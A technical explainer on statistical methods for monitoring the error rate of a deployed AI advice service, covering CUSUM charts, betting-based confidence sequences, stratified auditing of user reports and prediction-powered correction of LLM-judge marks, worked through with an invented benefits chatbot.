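Hospitals have used CUSUM charts to monitor rare yes-or-no outcomes, which are similar to wrong answers in that respect. In *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, Sibanda and Sibanda (2007) applied them to records of 4,028 births in 2005 at a hospital in Bristol. They looked for a rise in low Apgar scores, which indicate that a newborn is in poor condition five minutes after birth. For women who had not given birth before, the baseline rate was 0.60%, and the chart was designed to detect a 50% rise in the odds of a low score. With a threshold of 1, the chart gave a false alarm every 1,730 births on average and took an average of 710 births to detect the rise. With a threshold of 1.5, these averages increased to 4,420 and 1,300. The researchers chose 1 because they judged that, with so few cases, a higher threshold could miss a return to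 the hospital's earlier, worse rate.

The charts would have raised four alarms that year, two for first-time mothers and two for the others. The overall rate was 0.67%, compared with 0.44% in 2001 to 2004, or about ten more babies than expected. But with such a low threshold, the charts would have raised between one and two false alarms on average in a year of unchanged care, so four alarms are less striking than they look. Sibanda and Sibanda treat an alarm as a reason to check the data and then look for a cause, not as proof that care has got worse.

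Patients also differ in risk, as questions to an advisory system differ in difficulty. Cordier and colleagues describe an adjusted chart that scores each case against its expected risk. At the invented service, where 2% of simple questions and 12% of hard ones get wrong answers, a chart designed to detect a doubling of the odds would add 0.67 to its total for a wrong answer to a simple question and 0.58 for a hard one. A right answer would subtract 0.02 for a simple question and 0.11 for a hard one. If a reform brings in more hard questions, the overall error rate rises, but the adjusted total still tends to fall. An operator needs this adjustment to find out whether the system has got worse, but should leave it out to find out whether users are getting more wrong answers.

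All these calculations treat the audited answers as independent. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, recommends CUSUM-style monitoring for deployed language models but warns that their answers, users' follow-up questions and later feedback influence one another. Random sampling removes much of this dependence, but not the dependence caused by a fault that comes and goes from day to day.

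### Confidence sequences and tests by betting

An ordinary confidence interval is reliable only if the operator calculates it once. A 95% confidence sequence, an idea Darling and Robbins introduced in 1967, is a series of intervals, one after each observation, with a 95% chance that they all contain the true rate. The operator can check it daily and stop at any time, but the intervals have to be wider. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) quotes a formula for normally distributed data that makes the interval after 200 observations about twice as wide as the ordinary one.

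Many recent confidence sequences come from an idea called testing by betting. An imaginary gambler starts with £1 and, before each audit result, bets that the answer will be wrong, at odds that are fair if the error rate is 4%. If the stake is chosen to suit a rise to 8%, the gambler's money doubles after a wrong answer and falls by 4.2% after a right one. At an error rate of 4%, each bet multiplies the money by an average of 0.04 × 2 + 0.96 × 0.958, or 1.00, so the gambler neither gains nor loses on average.

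In a fair game, a gambler who starts with £1 has at most a one in 20 chance of reaching £20, however long the game goes on. An operator who raises an alarm when the gambler reaches £20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. If the error rate is 8% from the start, the gambler reaches £20 after about 200 audits on average.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, give the general rule. Each result multiplies the gambler's money by

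1 + λ(z − ε)

where z is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, ε is the highest acceptable error rate, and λ sets the size of the bet. In the example, ε is 0.04 and λ is 1.04. The gambler may change λ after every result, as long as each bet depends only on earlier results, so the operator does not have to guess the size of the rise in advance. Statisticians call the gambler's running fortune an e-process. To get a confidence sequence, they run a separate bet against every possible error rate and keep the rates against which the gambler has not yet reached £20.

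The CUSUM's two scores, 0.693 and −0.043, are the logarithms of the bet's multipliers, 2 and 0.958. But the CUSUM also resets to zero whenever it would fall below zero, which is like giving the gambler a fresh £1 whenever the old one has shrunk. With unlimited fresh starts, the gambler will eventually reach any target by luck. A fixed CUSUM threshold can therefore guarantee a long average time between false alarms, but not that there will probably never be one.

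### Podkopaev and Ramdas's risk monitor

The betting test above assumes that the operator knows the baseline exactly. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a monitor for the more usual case in which the baseline is itself an estimate. It also ignores changes too small to matter. The operator proceeds as follows:

1. It calculates an upper confidence bound on the baseline error rate from a labelled sample.
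2. It chooses a tolerance, the largest rise it is willing to ignore.
3. After each new audit or batch of audits, it updates a lower bound on the average error rate since monitoring began, taken from a confidence sequence.
4. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

If the operator splits a 5% allowance equally between the two bounds, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The method does not assume any particular kind of change, but experts must supply the right answers, either immediately or in delayed batches.

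Suppose the invented service has 2,000 baseline reviews with 80 errors. The upper bound on its baseline error rate is 4.95%. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the alarm goes off when the lower bound on the current rate passes 5.95%. If the error rate rises to 8% as monitoring begins, even a test with the ideal stake would need about 1,100 audits, or five and a half weeks, to raise the alarm. That is more than five times as long as with an exactly known baseline and no tolerance.

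Tolerance is useful because many changes in the data do no harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained an image classifier on clean handwritten digits, then fed it distorted ones and watched for a ten-point rise in errors. Some distortions barely affected its accuracy and led to no alarm. The most damaging one shifted the digit's position, although it looked the mildest to a human eye. An operator who watched only for changes in the images would have had little idea which ones mattered. In a second test, on photographs with artificial fog, only the thickest fog consistently caused a significant loss of accuracy.

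Later work extends the monitor in two ways. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds machine-made labels to a small number of true ones. Timans and colleagues test the error rate at each moment instead of its average since the start, which matters when a service has been running well for a long time.

### Rises that begin late

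If the error rate changes over time, Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor tracks its running average since monitoring began. Suppose the invented service runs at 4% for 40 weeks and then jumps to 8%. Ten weeks after the jump, the running average is only 4.8%. It takes 38 weeks from the jump to reach the alarm level of 5.95%, even if experts check every answer and there is no sampling error. By then users have received 76,000 extra wrong answers.

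Betting tests are similarly slow to detect a rise that follows a long good period. A gambler who keeps making the same bet through ten weeks at the 4% baseline will typically have less than a billionth of a penny left. If the rate then rises to 8%, winning back the losses and reaching £20 takes about 1,800 audits, or nine weeks, compared with one week for a rise at the start. The gambler loses less by betting nothing while the average error rate looks acceptable, but the worst-case delay that Timans and colleagues give still grows with the length of the good period. Shekhar and Ramdas studied a simple detector that raises an alarm when the intervals in a confidence sequence no longer share a common value, and found that its delay after a long good period also grows, roughly with the square root of that period's length.

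Change-point methods solve this by allowing for a rise that began recently. The CUSUM does so with its reset. A more general approach, which Podkopaev and Ramdas trace to a 1971 paper by Gary Lorden, is to start a new sequential test at every observation and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. If each test's probability of ever giving a false alarm is at most δ, the average run length is at least 1/δ observations.

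*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) combines e-processes in this way to build CUSUM-style charts with a guaranteed average run length, without requiring a precise model of the data. The guarantee makes detection slower. To guarantee an average of at least a year (10,400 audits) between false alarms, the invented service would set its CUSUM threshold at ln(10,400), or 9.2, and would detect a rise to 8% after about 520 audits. With the binomial model and the approximation above, a threshold of 4.7 would give the same average and a delay of about 245 audits. The guaranteed version suits an operator who doubts that errors are independent.

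Shekhar and Ramdas instead calculate a second confidence sequence backwards from the newest observation, alongside the usual one, and raise an alarm when the two no longer overlap. The method's average delay does not grow with the length of the good period. In one simulated trial, the mean of a stream of normally distributed data rose by 0.4 standard deviations after 800 observations, and the method raised an alarm 464 observations later. The delay varied with the inverse square of the size of the change, the same pattern as in fixed samples.

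Another option is to use only recent data. Timans and colleagues tried sliding windows, such as the last 50 observations, and report shorter detection delays but a greater risk of false alarms. On a stream of images with a steadily growing share of unfamiliar ones, a simple running average tracked the true error rate well but raised too many false alarms. The betting tests stayed within their false-alarm limit but took longer to raise an alarm.

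Researchers still disagree about which false-alarm guarantee to use. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) instead controls the average run length, which is the average time until a false alarm, and notes that the stricter limit often delays detection. The average run length is usually more practical for a service that will run for years, because an operator can investigate one false alarm a year. A test that limits the chance of ever raising one takes longer to detect a rise in errors after each good month, so it is least useful for a long-established service.

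### When people have acted on the advice

An operator can compare the system's advice with what happened later instead of asking experts to mark answers. This is cheaper, but the advice may have changed the outcome, an effect researchers call performativity. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) gives the example of a hospital system that estimates a patient's risk of septic shock under standard care. If doctors respond to a high estimate with extra treatment and the patient recovers, the correct warning looks like a false alarm.

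*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) examines the problem with a simulated model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Clinicians tend to schedule early follow-up appointments for patients with a high predicted risk. If the appointments work, fewer of these patients return, and the high-risk predictions seem less accurate than they are. The low-risk predictions can seem more accurate than they are, which can make it take longer to detect a real decline in the model's performance.

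The researchers introduced a sudden decline after 500 patients and compared several CUSUM charts over twelve scenarios. A chart that used the observed outcomes without correction was the fastest to detect the decline when it affected all patients, but partly because the apparent accuracy of the high-risk predictions had already fallen when the model went into use. In other scenarios it was among the slowest.

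Feng and colleagues' main correction gives more weight to patients who received a treatment that was unusual for people like them, so that they stand in for similar patients who were treated differently. This requires good estimates of how clinicians choose treatments, and it requires that some patients of every type receive each treatment. The second condition is less likely to hold when the model is more accurate, because clinicians follow it more closely. Assigning follow-up appointments partly at random removes the need to estimate clinicians' choices. In the simulations, this sped up detection when the decline affected patients who had an appointment, but slowed it when the decline affected patients without one, because randomisation left fewer of them to observe. The most powerful charts that accounted for treatment checked whether the predicted risks were too extreme in any of several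 patient groups, a measure that is harder to interpret than ordinary accuracy.

The same bias can affect a benefits service. If the chatbot wrongly tells people they are not entitled to a payment, most of them will not apply, so the service will never see the claims that would have succeeded and revealed the error. Those who apply anyway may be unusually well informed or have unusually strong cases, so their results cannot be assumed to represent everyone else's. Expert audits largely avoid this problem because a reviewer checks the answer against the rules and the facts the user gave, whatever the user did next.

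## Statistics of combining user reports with audits

A sequential test on expert audits uses only 200 of the invented service's 50,000 weekly answers. Users can report any of them, and most reports arrive long before the experts finish auditing a large sample. However, the number of reports depends on users' habits as well as on the error rate, so the operator needs audits to interpret it.

### What a count of reports can reveal

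In an ordinary week, users report 300 of the service's 2,000 wrong answers, or 15%, and 200 of its 48,000 right ones, or about 0.42%. Suppose the error rate rises from 4% to 5% and users still report right and wrong answers at the same rates. They now report 375 of 2,500 wrong answers and 198 of 47,500 right ones, so the weekly number of reports rises from 500 to 573.

If users decide independently whether to report, the weekly count has a standard deviation of about √500, or 22. An increase of 73 is more than three standard deviations, which chance alone would produce in fewer than one week in a thousand. A random audit needs about 2,560 reviews, or thirteen weeks, to have an 80% chance of detecting the same rise, because experts find about eight errors a week, give or take three, and the rise adds only two more.

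Larger rises show up sooner. At an error rate of 8%, users would send about 113 reports a day instead of 71, a difference of nearly five standard deviations in one day's count.

Real counts vary more than this, because a news story or a school holiday can change the behaviour of many users at once. If users' willingness to report varies by 10% from week to week, the standard deviation of the count is √(500 + 50²), or 55. The increase of 73 is only 1.3 standard deviations, which is unremarkable. An operator should estimate the standard deviation from past weekly counts instead of using the square root of the count.

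### Why the same count has several explanations

Let e be the error rate, s the share of wrong answers that users report, and f the share of right answers that they report. The report rate r is then

r = e × s + (1 − e) × f

and solving for the error rate gives

e = (r − f) / (s − f)

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) derives an equivalent equation for people who report harm from a system such as a loan algorithm. It points out that reports alone are not enough to estimate s and f. The operator observes r, but this leaves one equation with three unknowns. The values in each of the last four rows below produce 573 reports.

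| What happened | Error rate | Wrong answers reported | Right answers reported | Reports | Share of reports that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 4% | 15.0% | 0.42% | 500 | 60% |
| More errors | 5% | 15.0% | 0.42% | 573 | 65% |
| Users report everything more readily | 4% | 17.2% | 0.48% | 573 | 60% |
| Users notice more of the errors | 4% | 18.6% | 0.42% | 573 | 65% |
| Many more errors, harder to notice | 6% | 12.6% | 0.42% | 573 | 66% |

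A larger feedback button could easily make users 15% more willing to report, which would raise the number of reports as much as if the error rate had risen by a quarter. The operator could also miss a real increase in errors. If the error rate rose to 5% while users became 13% less willing to report, the count would stay at 500.

Having experts check the reported answers helps only a little. They would have to review about 490 of the 573 to tell whether 65% or 60% of the reports were justified, and they still would not know whether there were more errors or users had noticed more of them. Auditing a random sample of all answers can show which is true, because the experts mark each answer the same way whether or not a user reported it.

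Ratings have the same problem. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) show that many combinations of answer quality and response rates fit the same counts of thumbs-up and thumbs-down, so they use outside estimates of how readily users respond to narrow the possibilities. Ratings can be too harsh or too generous. They cite a service whose ratings implied 34% quality when the corrected figure was 83%, while *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) estimates that customers who left no rating were less satisfied than those who did.

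### Comparing reports between subjects

Comparing subjects removes the effect of any change in reporting habits that they all share. Suppose the error rate for housing benefit, the subject of one answer in ten, rises from 4% to 14%. Housing reports rise from 50 to 123 a week, and the total again rises from 500 to 573. A larger feedback button would instead raise housing reports to about 57 and reports on every other subject by a similar proportion.

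After the rise, housing accounts for 21% of reports but only 10% of answers, so it is overrepresented by a factor of 2.1. Dai and colleagues show how to turn such a factor into a minimum for the relative risk, which is the subject's error rate divided by the overall error rate. The operator has to assume a limit on how far the subject's reports per wrong answer exceed the average. If they are at most 1.25 times the average, the relative risk is at least 2.1 / 1.25, or 1.7. The true relative risk here is 14% / 5%, or 2.8, so the minimum is correct but well below the true value.

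Within a week, this comparison can identify housing benefit as the likely source of the trouble. It would miss a faulty model update that raised the error rate equally for every subject, because each subject's share of the reports would stay the same.

### Weighting reported and unreported answers

An operator who audits only reported answers will find that 60% are wrong, fifteen times the true error rate. Auditing some unreported answers as well does not by itself remove the bias. If experts check 100 reported and 100 unreported answers, they will find about 60 errors in the first group and three or four in the second, an overall error rate of 32%.

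The remedy is to treat reported and unreported answers as separate strata, meaning groups that the operator samples separately, and to weight each stratum's error rate by its share of traffic:

error rate = W_R × e_R + W_U × e_U

Here W_R and W_U are the shares of answers that users did and did not report, and e_R and e_U are the error rates that the audit finds in each group. Users reported 1% of answers, so the estimated overall error rate is 0.01 × 60% + 0.99 × 3.43%, or about 4%.

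We can also get this result by counting how many answers each audited one stands for. The experts check 100 of the 500 reported answers, so each has a one in five chance of selection and stands for five answers. Each of the 100 audited unreported answers stands for 495. On average, the experts find 60 wrong answers in the reported sample and 3.43 in the unreported one, so the expected total is 60 × 5 + 3.43 × 495, or about 2,000 wrong answers. Statisticians call this method inverse-probability weighting, because each weight is one divided by the chance of selection, and the result the Horvitz–Thompson estimate.

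The same weighting works when the chance of selection differs from one answer to the next. An operator could make answers about large payments ten times as likely to be audited, or favour answers for which an LLM judge's confidence is low. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) describes GLIDE, a software library that supports such designs. Poorly chosen selection chances make the estimate less precise but do not bias it, provided that the operator records every answer's chance and none is zero. For example, if the operator never audits answers in Welsh, weighting cannot correct for their absence.

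This method is called two-phase sampling. The operator first collects easy-to-collect information about every answer, such as whether a user reported it, and then has experts mark a subset. The method needs a fixed cut-off for reports, such as seven days after the answer. An answer that a user first reports on the ninth day stays in the unreported stratum, which makes the strata slightly less useful but does not bias the estimate.

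### Dividing the audits between the strata

If the experts check n_R reported and n_U unreported answers, the variance of the weighted estimate is

W_R² × S_R² / n_R + W_U² × S_U² / n_U

where S² is e × (1 − e), the variance of right-or-wrong marks within a stratum. (The formula leaves out a small correction for sampling without replacement.)

To find the best division, consider where to spend one more audit. An extra audit in a stratum that already has n changes its term from W²S²/n to W²S²/(n + 1), which reduces the variance by

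W² × S² / [n × (n + 1)]

Each audit should go to whichever stratum offers the larger reduction. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) shows that assigning audits one at a time in this way gives the best possible division for any total number of audits. The reductions in the two strata are about equal when W × S / n is the same in both, so the number of audits in each stratum should be proportional to W × S. This rule, called Neyman allocation, dates from Jerzy Neyman's *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934).

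For the invented service, the two products are

reported: 0.01 × √(0.60 × 0.40) = 0.0049

unreported: 0.99 × √(0.034 × 0.966) = 0.180

Reported answers therefore get 0.0049 / 0.185, or 2.6%, of the audits, which is about five out of 200.

| Reported answers audited | Unreported answers audited | Standard error (percentage points) | Simple random audits needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
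| 2 | 198 | 1.33 | 218 |
| 5 | 195 | 1.31 | 224 |
| 50 | 150 | 1.47 | 177 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.80 | 118 |
| 150 | 50 | 2.55 | 59 |

The best division of 200 audits between reported and unreported answers reduces the variance by only about 11% compared with drawing all 200 at random. An even split is much worse than ignoring the reports, because it leaves 100 audits for the 99% of traffic that contains most of the errors and uses the other 100 on reported answers, which can hardly affect the total. An operator may still want to read 50 reported answers a week to find out what is going wrong, but its estimate of the error rate will then be less precise.

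If some reviews take longer than others, the number of audits in each stratum should be proportional to W × S divided by the square root of the time one review takes. For example, if reviewing a reported answer takes a quarter of the usual time because the user has already pointed out the problem, the reported stratum gets about eleven audits instead of five.

Neyman allocation also requires the error rate in each stratum, which the operator is trying to find out. A small pilot can badly mislead. If experts check ten unreported answers, there is a 71% chance that they will find no errors, and an operator who trusted that result would stop auditing unreported answers. Morikawa and colleagues' method avoids this. Before each audit, it picks a variance for each stratum at random from a range of plausible values, which is wide when the stratum has few audits. A stratum with few audits is therefore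 sometimes assigned a high variance and audited again. Dividing the audits in proportion to traffic is simpler, and *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) found it more accurate than Neyman allocation on some tasks where the variances had to be estimated.

Five audits are also too few for the usual confidence interval within a stratum; Merad and colleagues recommend at least 50. This matters little here because reported answers are only 1% of traffic. If their estimated error rate were 20 percentage points too high, the overall estimate would be only 0.2 points too high.

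### Why reports improve the estimate so little

The gain from using reports depends on how closely they track errors. The usual measure of this is R², the squared correlation between reports and errors, which is 1 if users report every wrong answer and no right ones. For the invented service, R² is only 0.08, so weighting a random audit by reported and unreported answers reduces the variance by 8%. Neyman allocation adds nearly three percentage points to that reduction.

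Most of the shortfall comes from errors that users do not report. If the operator could filter out all 200 reports about right answers, the reduction in variance would improve only from 11% to 15%, because 1,700 wrong answers would still be among the unreported ones. If users instead reported 60% of wrong answers, with those 200 reports left in, the reduction would be 54%. The operator would therefore benefit far more from making it easier for users to notice and report errors than from filtering reports.

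Dividing the answers by something other than user reports, such as question difficulty, may work better. If one question in five is hard, and the error rate is 12% for hard questions and 2% for simple ones, Neyman allocation assigns 73 of the 200 audits to hard questions and reduces the variance of the estimated error rate by 18% compared with simple random sampling. The operator needs to know only which questions are hard and does not have to wait for users to respond.

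### Estimating the share of errors that users report

The operator can use the equation for the report rate if it knows s, the share of wrong answers that users report. It estimates s by linking each audited answer to any report about it. The experts should not see the reports while marking, since a complaint might influence their judgement.

Each week, the random audit contains about eight wrong answers, of which users have reported 1.2 on average. The chance that they have reported none of the eight is 27%. After ten weeks, the experts might have found 80 errors, 12 of them reported by users. The estimate of s would then be 15%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 9% to 24%.

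Auditing reported answers separately gives a better estimate. Suppose the operator uses 50 of its 2,000 audits over those ten weeks to check randomly chosen reports. The experts find that about 60% are justified, which implies 300 justified reports a week. Dividing this by the estimated 2,000 wrong answers a week again gives 15%, now with an interval of roughly 10% to 20%. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes about equally from the share of justified reports and the total number of errors.

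Even this is far too slow to explain a sudden jump in reports. If users became 15% more willing to report, s would rise from 15% to 17.2%. For an 80% chance of detecting that change by linking, the operator would need about 1,700 audited errors, or four years of weekly audits. Linking can provide a rough long-run value for s and reveal a large change, such as a halving after someone moved the feedback button to a menu. To interpret a jump in a single week, the operator is better off auditing more answers and measuring the error rate directly.

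### Marking every answer cheaply and correcting the result

Since reports miss so many errors, an operator may want another cheap signal, such as marks from an LLM judge. Two properties determine how useful the judge is. Its sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that it marks wrong, and its specificity is the share of right answers that it marks right. (For user reports, the equivalents are 15% and 99.6%.)

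Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. Each week it marks as wrong 1,600 of the 2,000 wrong answers and 2,400 of the 48,000 right ones. That is 4,000 answers, or 8% of the total, when the true error rate is 4%. Chance variation is tiny with so many marks, so an operator who trusted the judge would have a very precise but incorrect estimate.

*Prediction-powered inference* is a method that corrects such marks with a random expert audit. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced it under that name, found that intervals based on uncorrected predictions missed the true value in all of its applications. With 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the estimate is

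average judge mark over all answers + average of (expert mark − judge mark) over the audited answers

In an average audit of 200 answers, the experts mark eight wrong and the judge marks sixteen. The average gap is (8 − 16) / 200, or −4 percentage points, so the judge's 8% is corrected to 4%. A biased judge does not bias the corrected estimate, because the average gap in a random sample differs from the average gap in all traffic only by chance.

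#### When cheap marks make the estimate worse

The correction adds its own chance variation. With 50,000 judge marks, nearly all the variance of the estimate comes from the gap:

(share of answers on which expert and judge disagree − average gap²) / number of audits

The judge and the experts disagree on 5.6% of answers, so the corrected estimate has a variance of (0.056 − 0.0016) / 200. This is 42% higher than the variance of an estimate from the experts' marks alone, which is 0.0384 / 200.

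A tuned version, usually called PPI++, solves this by using only part of the judge's information:

average expert mark over the audited answers + λ × (average judge mark over all answers − average judge mark over the audited answers)

The weight λ is 0 for a plain audit and 1 for the original correction. The best value is close to the covariance between the expert and judge marks divided by the variance of the judge's marks. Here that ratio is 0.39. Suppose the judge marks 10% of the audited answers as wrong, compared with 8% of all answers. The audited sample probably also contains too many real errors by chance. If the experts find nine errors, or 4.5%, the tuned estimate is 4.5% − 0.39 × 2%, or 3.7%.

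With a good choice of λ, the variance falls by about R². Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to calculate it from figures that an operator may already have. In the notation used here, their formula becomes

R² = e × (1 − e) × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)² / [m × (1 − m)]

where e is the error rate and m is the share of answers that the judge marks wrong. The table compares user reports, the judge described above, and a stricter judge with the same sensitivity but fewer mistakes on right answers.

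| Cheap mark | Sensitivity | Specificity | Uncorrected error rate | Change in variance, untuned | Change in variance, tuned | Random audits that 200 are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User reports | 15% | 99.6% | 1.0% | −3% | −8% | 218 |
| First judge | 80% | 95% | 8.0% | +42% | −29% | 283 |
| Stricter judge | 80% | 99% | 4.2% | −54% | −60% | 501 |

Specificity matters so much because there are 24 right answers for every wrong one. Raising it from 95% to 99% removes 1,920 mistaken marks a week, almost as many as there are real errors. The last column shows the effective sample size, Merad and colleagues' term for the number of expert labels that would give an equally narrow interval on their own.

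For user reports, the tuned estimate and the weighted two-stratum estimate from a random audit are equally precise in large samples, since both use the same information. Survey statisticians have long known the method in other forms. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) explains that the untuned version matches the difference estimator and the tuned version matches the generalised regression estimator.

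By the R² rule, detecting a rise in the error rate from 4% to 5% takes about 2,350 expert reviews with user reports, 1,800 with the first judge and 1,000 with the stricter judge. At 200 reviews a week, that is about twelve, nine and five weeks, respectively. These figures are rough because R² changes with the error rate.

#### Conditions for a valid correction

The experts must audit a random sample of the answers that the judge has marked, or the operator must know each answer's chance of being selected and weight the audited answers by the inverse of that chance. If the experts check only answers that users reported, they will measure the judge's average gap on an unusual group, and the correction will be wrong for the rest of the traffic, however many answers they check.

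The operator also must not adjust the judge on the same answers that it uses for the correction. If an engineer rewrites the judge's instructions until it agrees with the experts on 200 audited answers, the gap between judge and experts will be smaller on those answers than elsewhere. Song and colleagues call this double-dipping and warn that it makes intervals too narrow. They also show that for small samples of normally distributed data, tuning helps only if the correlation between non-expert and expert marks exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of audited answers. Right-or-wrong marks are not normally distributed, but as a rough guide, the invented service would need at least fifteen audits before its user reports helped.

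An old correction may no longer apply. Suppose the first judge's specificity drops from 95% to 93% because users have started asking longer questions. The judge now marks 9.9% of answers as wrong. If the operator subtracts last month's gap of four points, the error rate will seem to have risen to 5.9% when it is still 4%. Merad and colleagues describe correcting traffic with audits collected earlier as a typical way for the method's assumptions to fail.

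To monitor continuously, the operator can calculate a new estimate each week and use it in a sequential test, as Zhang and colleagues do. The test keeps its limit on false alarms if the operator sets λ using only data from earlier weeks. Otherwise, chance patterns in this week's audit could influence the weight given to this week's judge marks.

#### Correcting by sensitivity and specificity

An older correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, uses the judge's measured sensitivity and specificity:

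e = (m + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the equation for the report rate, with an LLM judge in place of users. It gives (0.08 − 0.05) / 0.75, or 4%, if the operator knows both properties exactly. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies this kind of correction to language models and estimates the two properties from answers that people have marked.

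When errors are rare, small mistakes in those estimates greatly change the result. The estimated error rate drops to 2.7% if the measured specificity is 94% instead of 95%, and rises to 5.3% if it is 96%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with an imperfect judge, the Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise in large samples than even untuned prediction-powered inference. For the first judge and 200 audits, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points with the Rogan–Gladen correction, 1.6 with the untuned method, 1.4 with the experts' marks alone and 1.2 with the tuned method.

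### Letting a jump in reports trigger an audit

User reports add little to the precision of a weekly estimate, but the operator can use them to decide when a larger audit is worthwhile. Drug regulators already use reports this way. Dai and colleagues' paper on aggregated individual reporting describes the American system for reporting vaccine side effects. When a side effect appears in reports more often than expected, officials investigate that vaccine and side effect further.

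The invented service could use a two-step rule:

1. Each week, the operator counts the reports. If there are more than 545, about two standard deviations above the usual 500, it orders a larger audit.
2. Experts check a random sample of all that week's answers, reported or not. The operator raises an alarm only if the sample contains too many errors.

The size of the jump in reports helps determine how many answers to audit. Each percentage-point increase in the error rate adds about 73 reports, so a count of 573 calls for a sample large enough to detect a rise to 5%, and a count of 646 calls for one large enough to detect a rise to 6%. The answers are already in the log, so the only delay is the expert review. Suppose the operator can bring in enough reviewers to check 1,000 answers a week when needed.

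With an error rate of 5%, the count passes 545 in about 88% of weeks, so the trigger takes 1.1 weeks on average. Checking 2,640 answers takes another 2.6 weeks, for a total delay of 3.8 weeks. For larger rises, the trigger nearly always comes at the end of the first week.

| Rise in error rate | Weeks with 200 routine audits | Extra wrong answers by then | Weeks with the two-step rule | Extra wrong answers by then |
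|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% to 5% | 13.2 | 6,600 | 3.8 | 1,900 |
| 4% to 6% | 3.6 | 3,600 | 1.7 | 1,700 |
| 4% to 8% | 1.1 | 2,100 | 1.2 | 2,400 |

Both methods have an 80% chance of confirming the rise once the experts have checked the full sample. The two-step rule saves the most time on small rises, where a routine audit is slowest. It has no advantage for a rise to 8% because the operator waits a week before looking at the count. Daily counts would remove most of that wait.

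The number of extra reviews depends mainly on how often reports jump when the error rate has not risen. If the error rate stays at 4% and users' habits do not change, about one week in 46 has more than 545 reports. An operator that responds to each of these weeks with a full sample of 2,640 will need about 3,000 reviews a year beyond the 10,400 routine ones. Saving these reviews for weeks when reports jump is much more effective than spreading them evenly over the year. Spreading them would raise the routine audit only from 200 to about 257 reviews a week and shorten the delay in detecting a rise to 5% from 13.2 weeks to 10.3.

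False alarms are rare because they require both an unusual number of reports and an audit that overstates the error rate by chance. If each larger audit has a 5% false-alarm rate, a false alarm will occur about once every eighteen years. The operator can therefore set a lower threshold for reports if it has enough reviewers for the additional audits.

The delay is longer if reporting habits are unstable. If users' willingness to report varies by 10% from week to week, a threshold of two standard deviations is about 610 reports. An error rate of 5% produces that many reports in 28% of weeks, so the trigger takes 3.6 weeks on average and the total delay is 6.3 weeks. This is still less than half the delay of the routine audit.

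If a new feedback button permanently changes users' habits and raises the count to 573 reports, the count will trigger an audit almost every week. Once a larger audit has found no rise in errors, the operator should reset its expected number of reports. The operator can also link the about 100 wrong answers in that audit to user reports to update its estimate of the share of wrong answers that users report.

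The rule cannot detect a rise in plausible errors that nobody reports, so the operator still needs to run routine random audits.

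## Simulation studies of monitoring with few expert labels

The delays calculated for the hypothetical service depend on figures that a real operator can only estimate, such as the share of wrong answers that users report, assumed here to be 15%. Simulations help show how much this uncertainty matters. In these simulations, researchers take answers whose quality they already know and hide most of the labels.

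### Estimating quality from thumbs-up and thumbs-down

Morandi and Viswanathan tested whether users' ratings alone can reveal the quality of a system's answers. They took 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with four model answers to each prompt, and counted an answer as good if GPT-4 had scored it at least seven out of ten. By that standard, 62.5% of the answers were good. A clustering program sorted just over half of the prompts into 18 topics but could not place the rest. The researchers dropped the unplaced prompts, which left 10,232 of the 20,000 answers.

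Simulated users then rated some of the answers. Their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were always correct, but they rated bad answers more often than good ones. They rated 2% to 12% of good answers, depending on the topic, and rated bad answers up to ten times as often. Of the roughly 1,700 ratings, only 26.2% were positive.

| Method | What it assumes about users | Estimated share of good answers | 95% interval |
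|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | They rate good and bad answers equally often | 26.2% | none given |
| Basic topic model | The same, but only within each topic | 36.4% | 33.1% to 39.5% |
| Shared response rates | They rate bad answers more often, by the same factor in every topic | 84.7% | 83.2% to 86.0% |
| Separate response rates | Habits differ by topic, and little is known about them | 30.0% | 14.0% to 52.7% |
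| Informed model | Habits differ by topic, but typical values are roughly known | 54.8% | 37.6% to 72.0% |

Only the informed model's interval contained the true share. The basic topic model and the model with shared response rates gave narrow intervals that missed it by more than 20 percentage points.

Ratings alone cannot show what share of answers are good, for the same reason that a count of reports cannot. Suppose 1,000 answers on one topic receive 40 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down. If 40% of the answers are good, users rated 10% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. If 80% are good, users rated 5% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. Both explanations fit the ratings exactly, and so does any share in between, given suitable response rates. Collecting a hundred times as many ratings would not help, because both explanations would still predict the same proportions.

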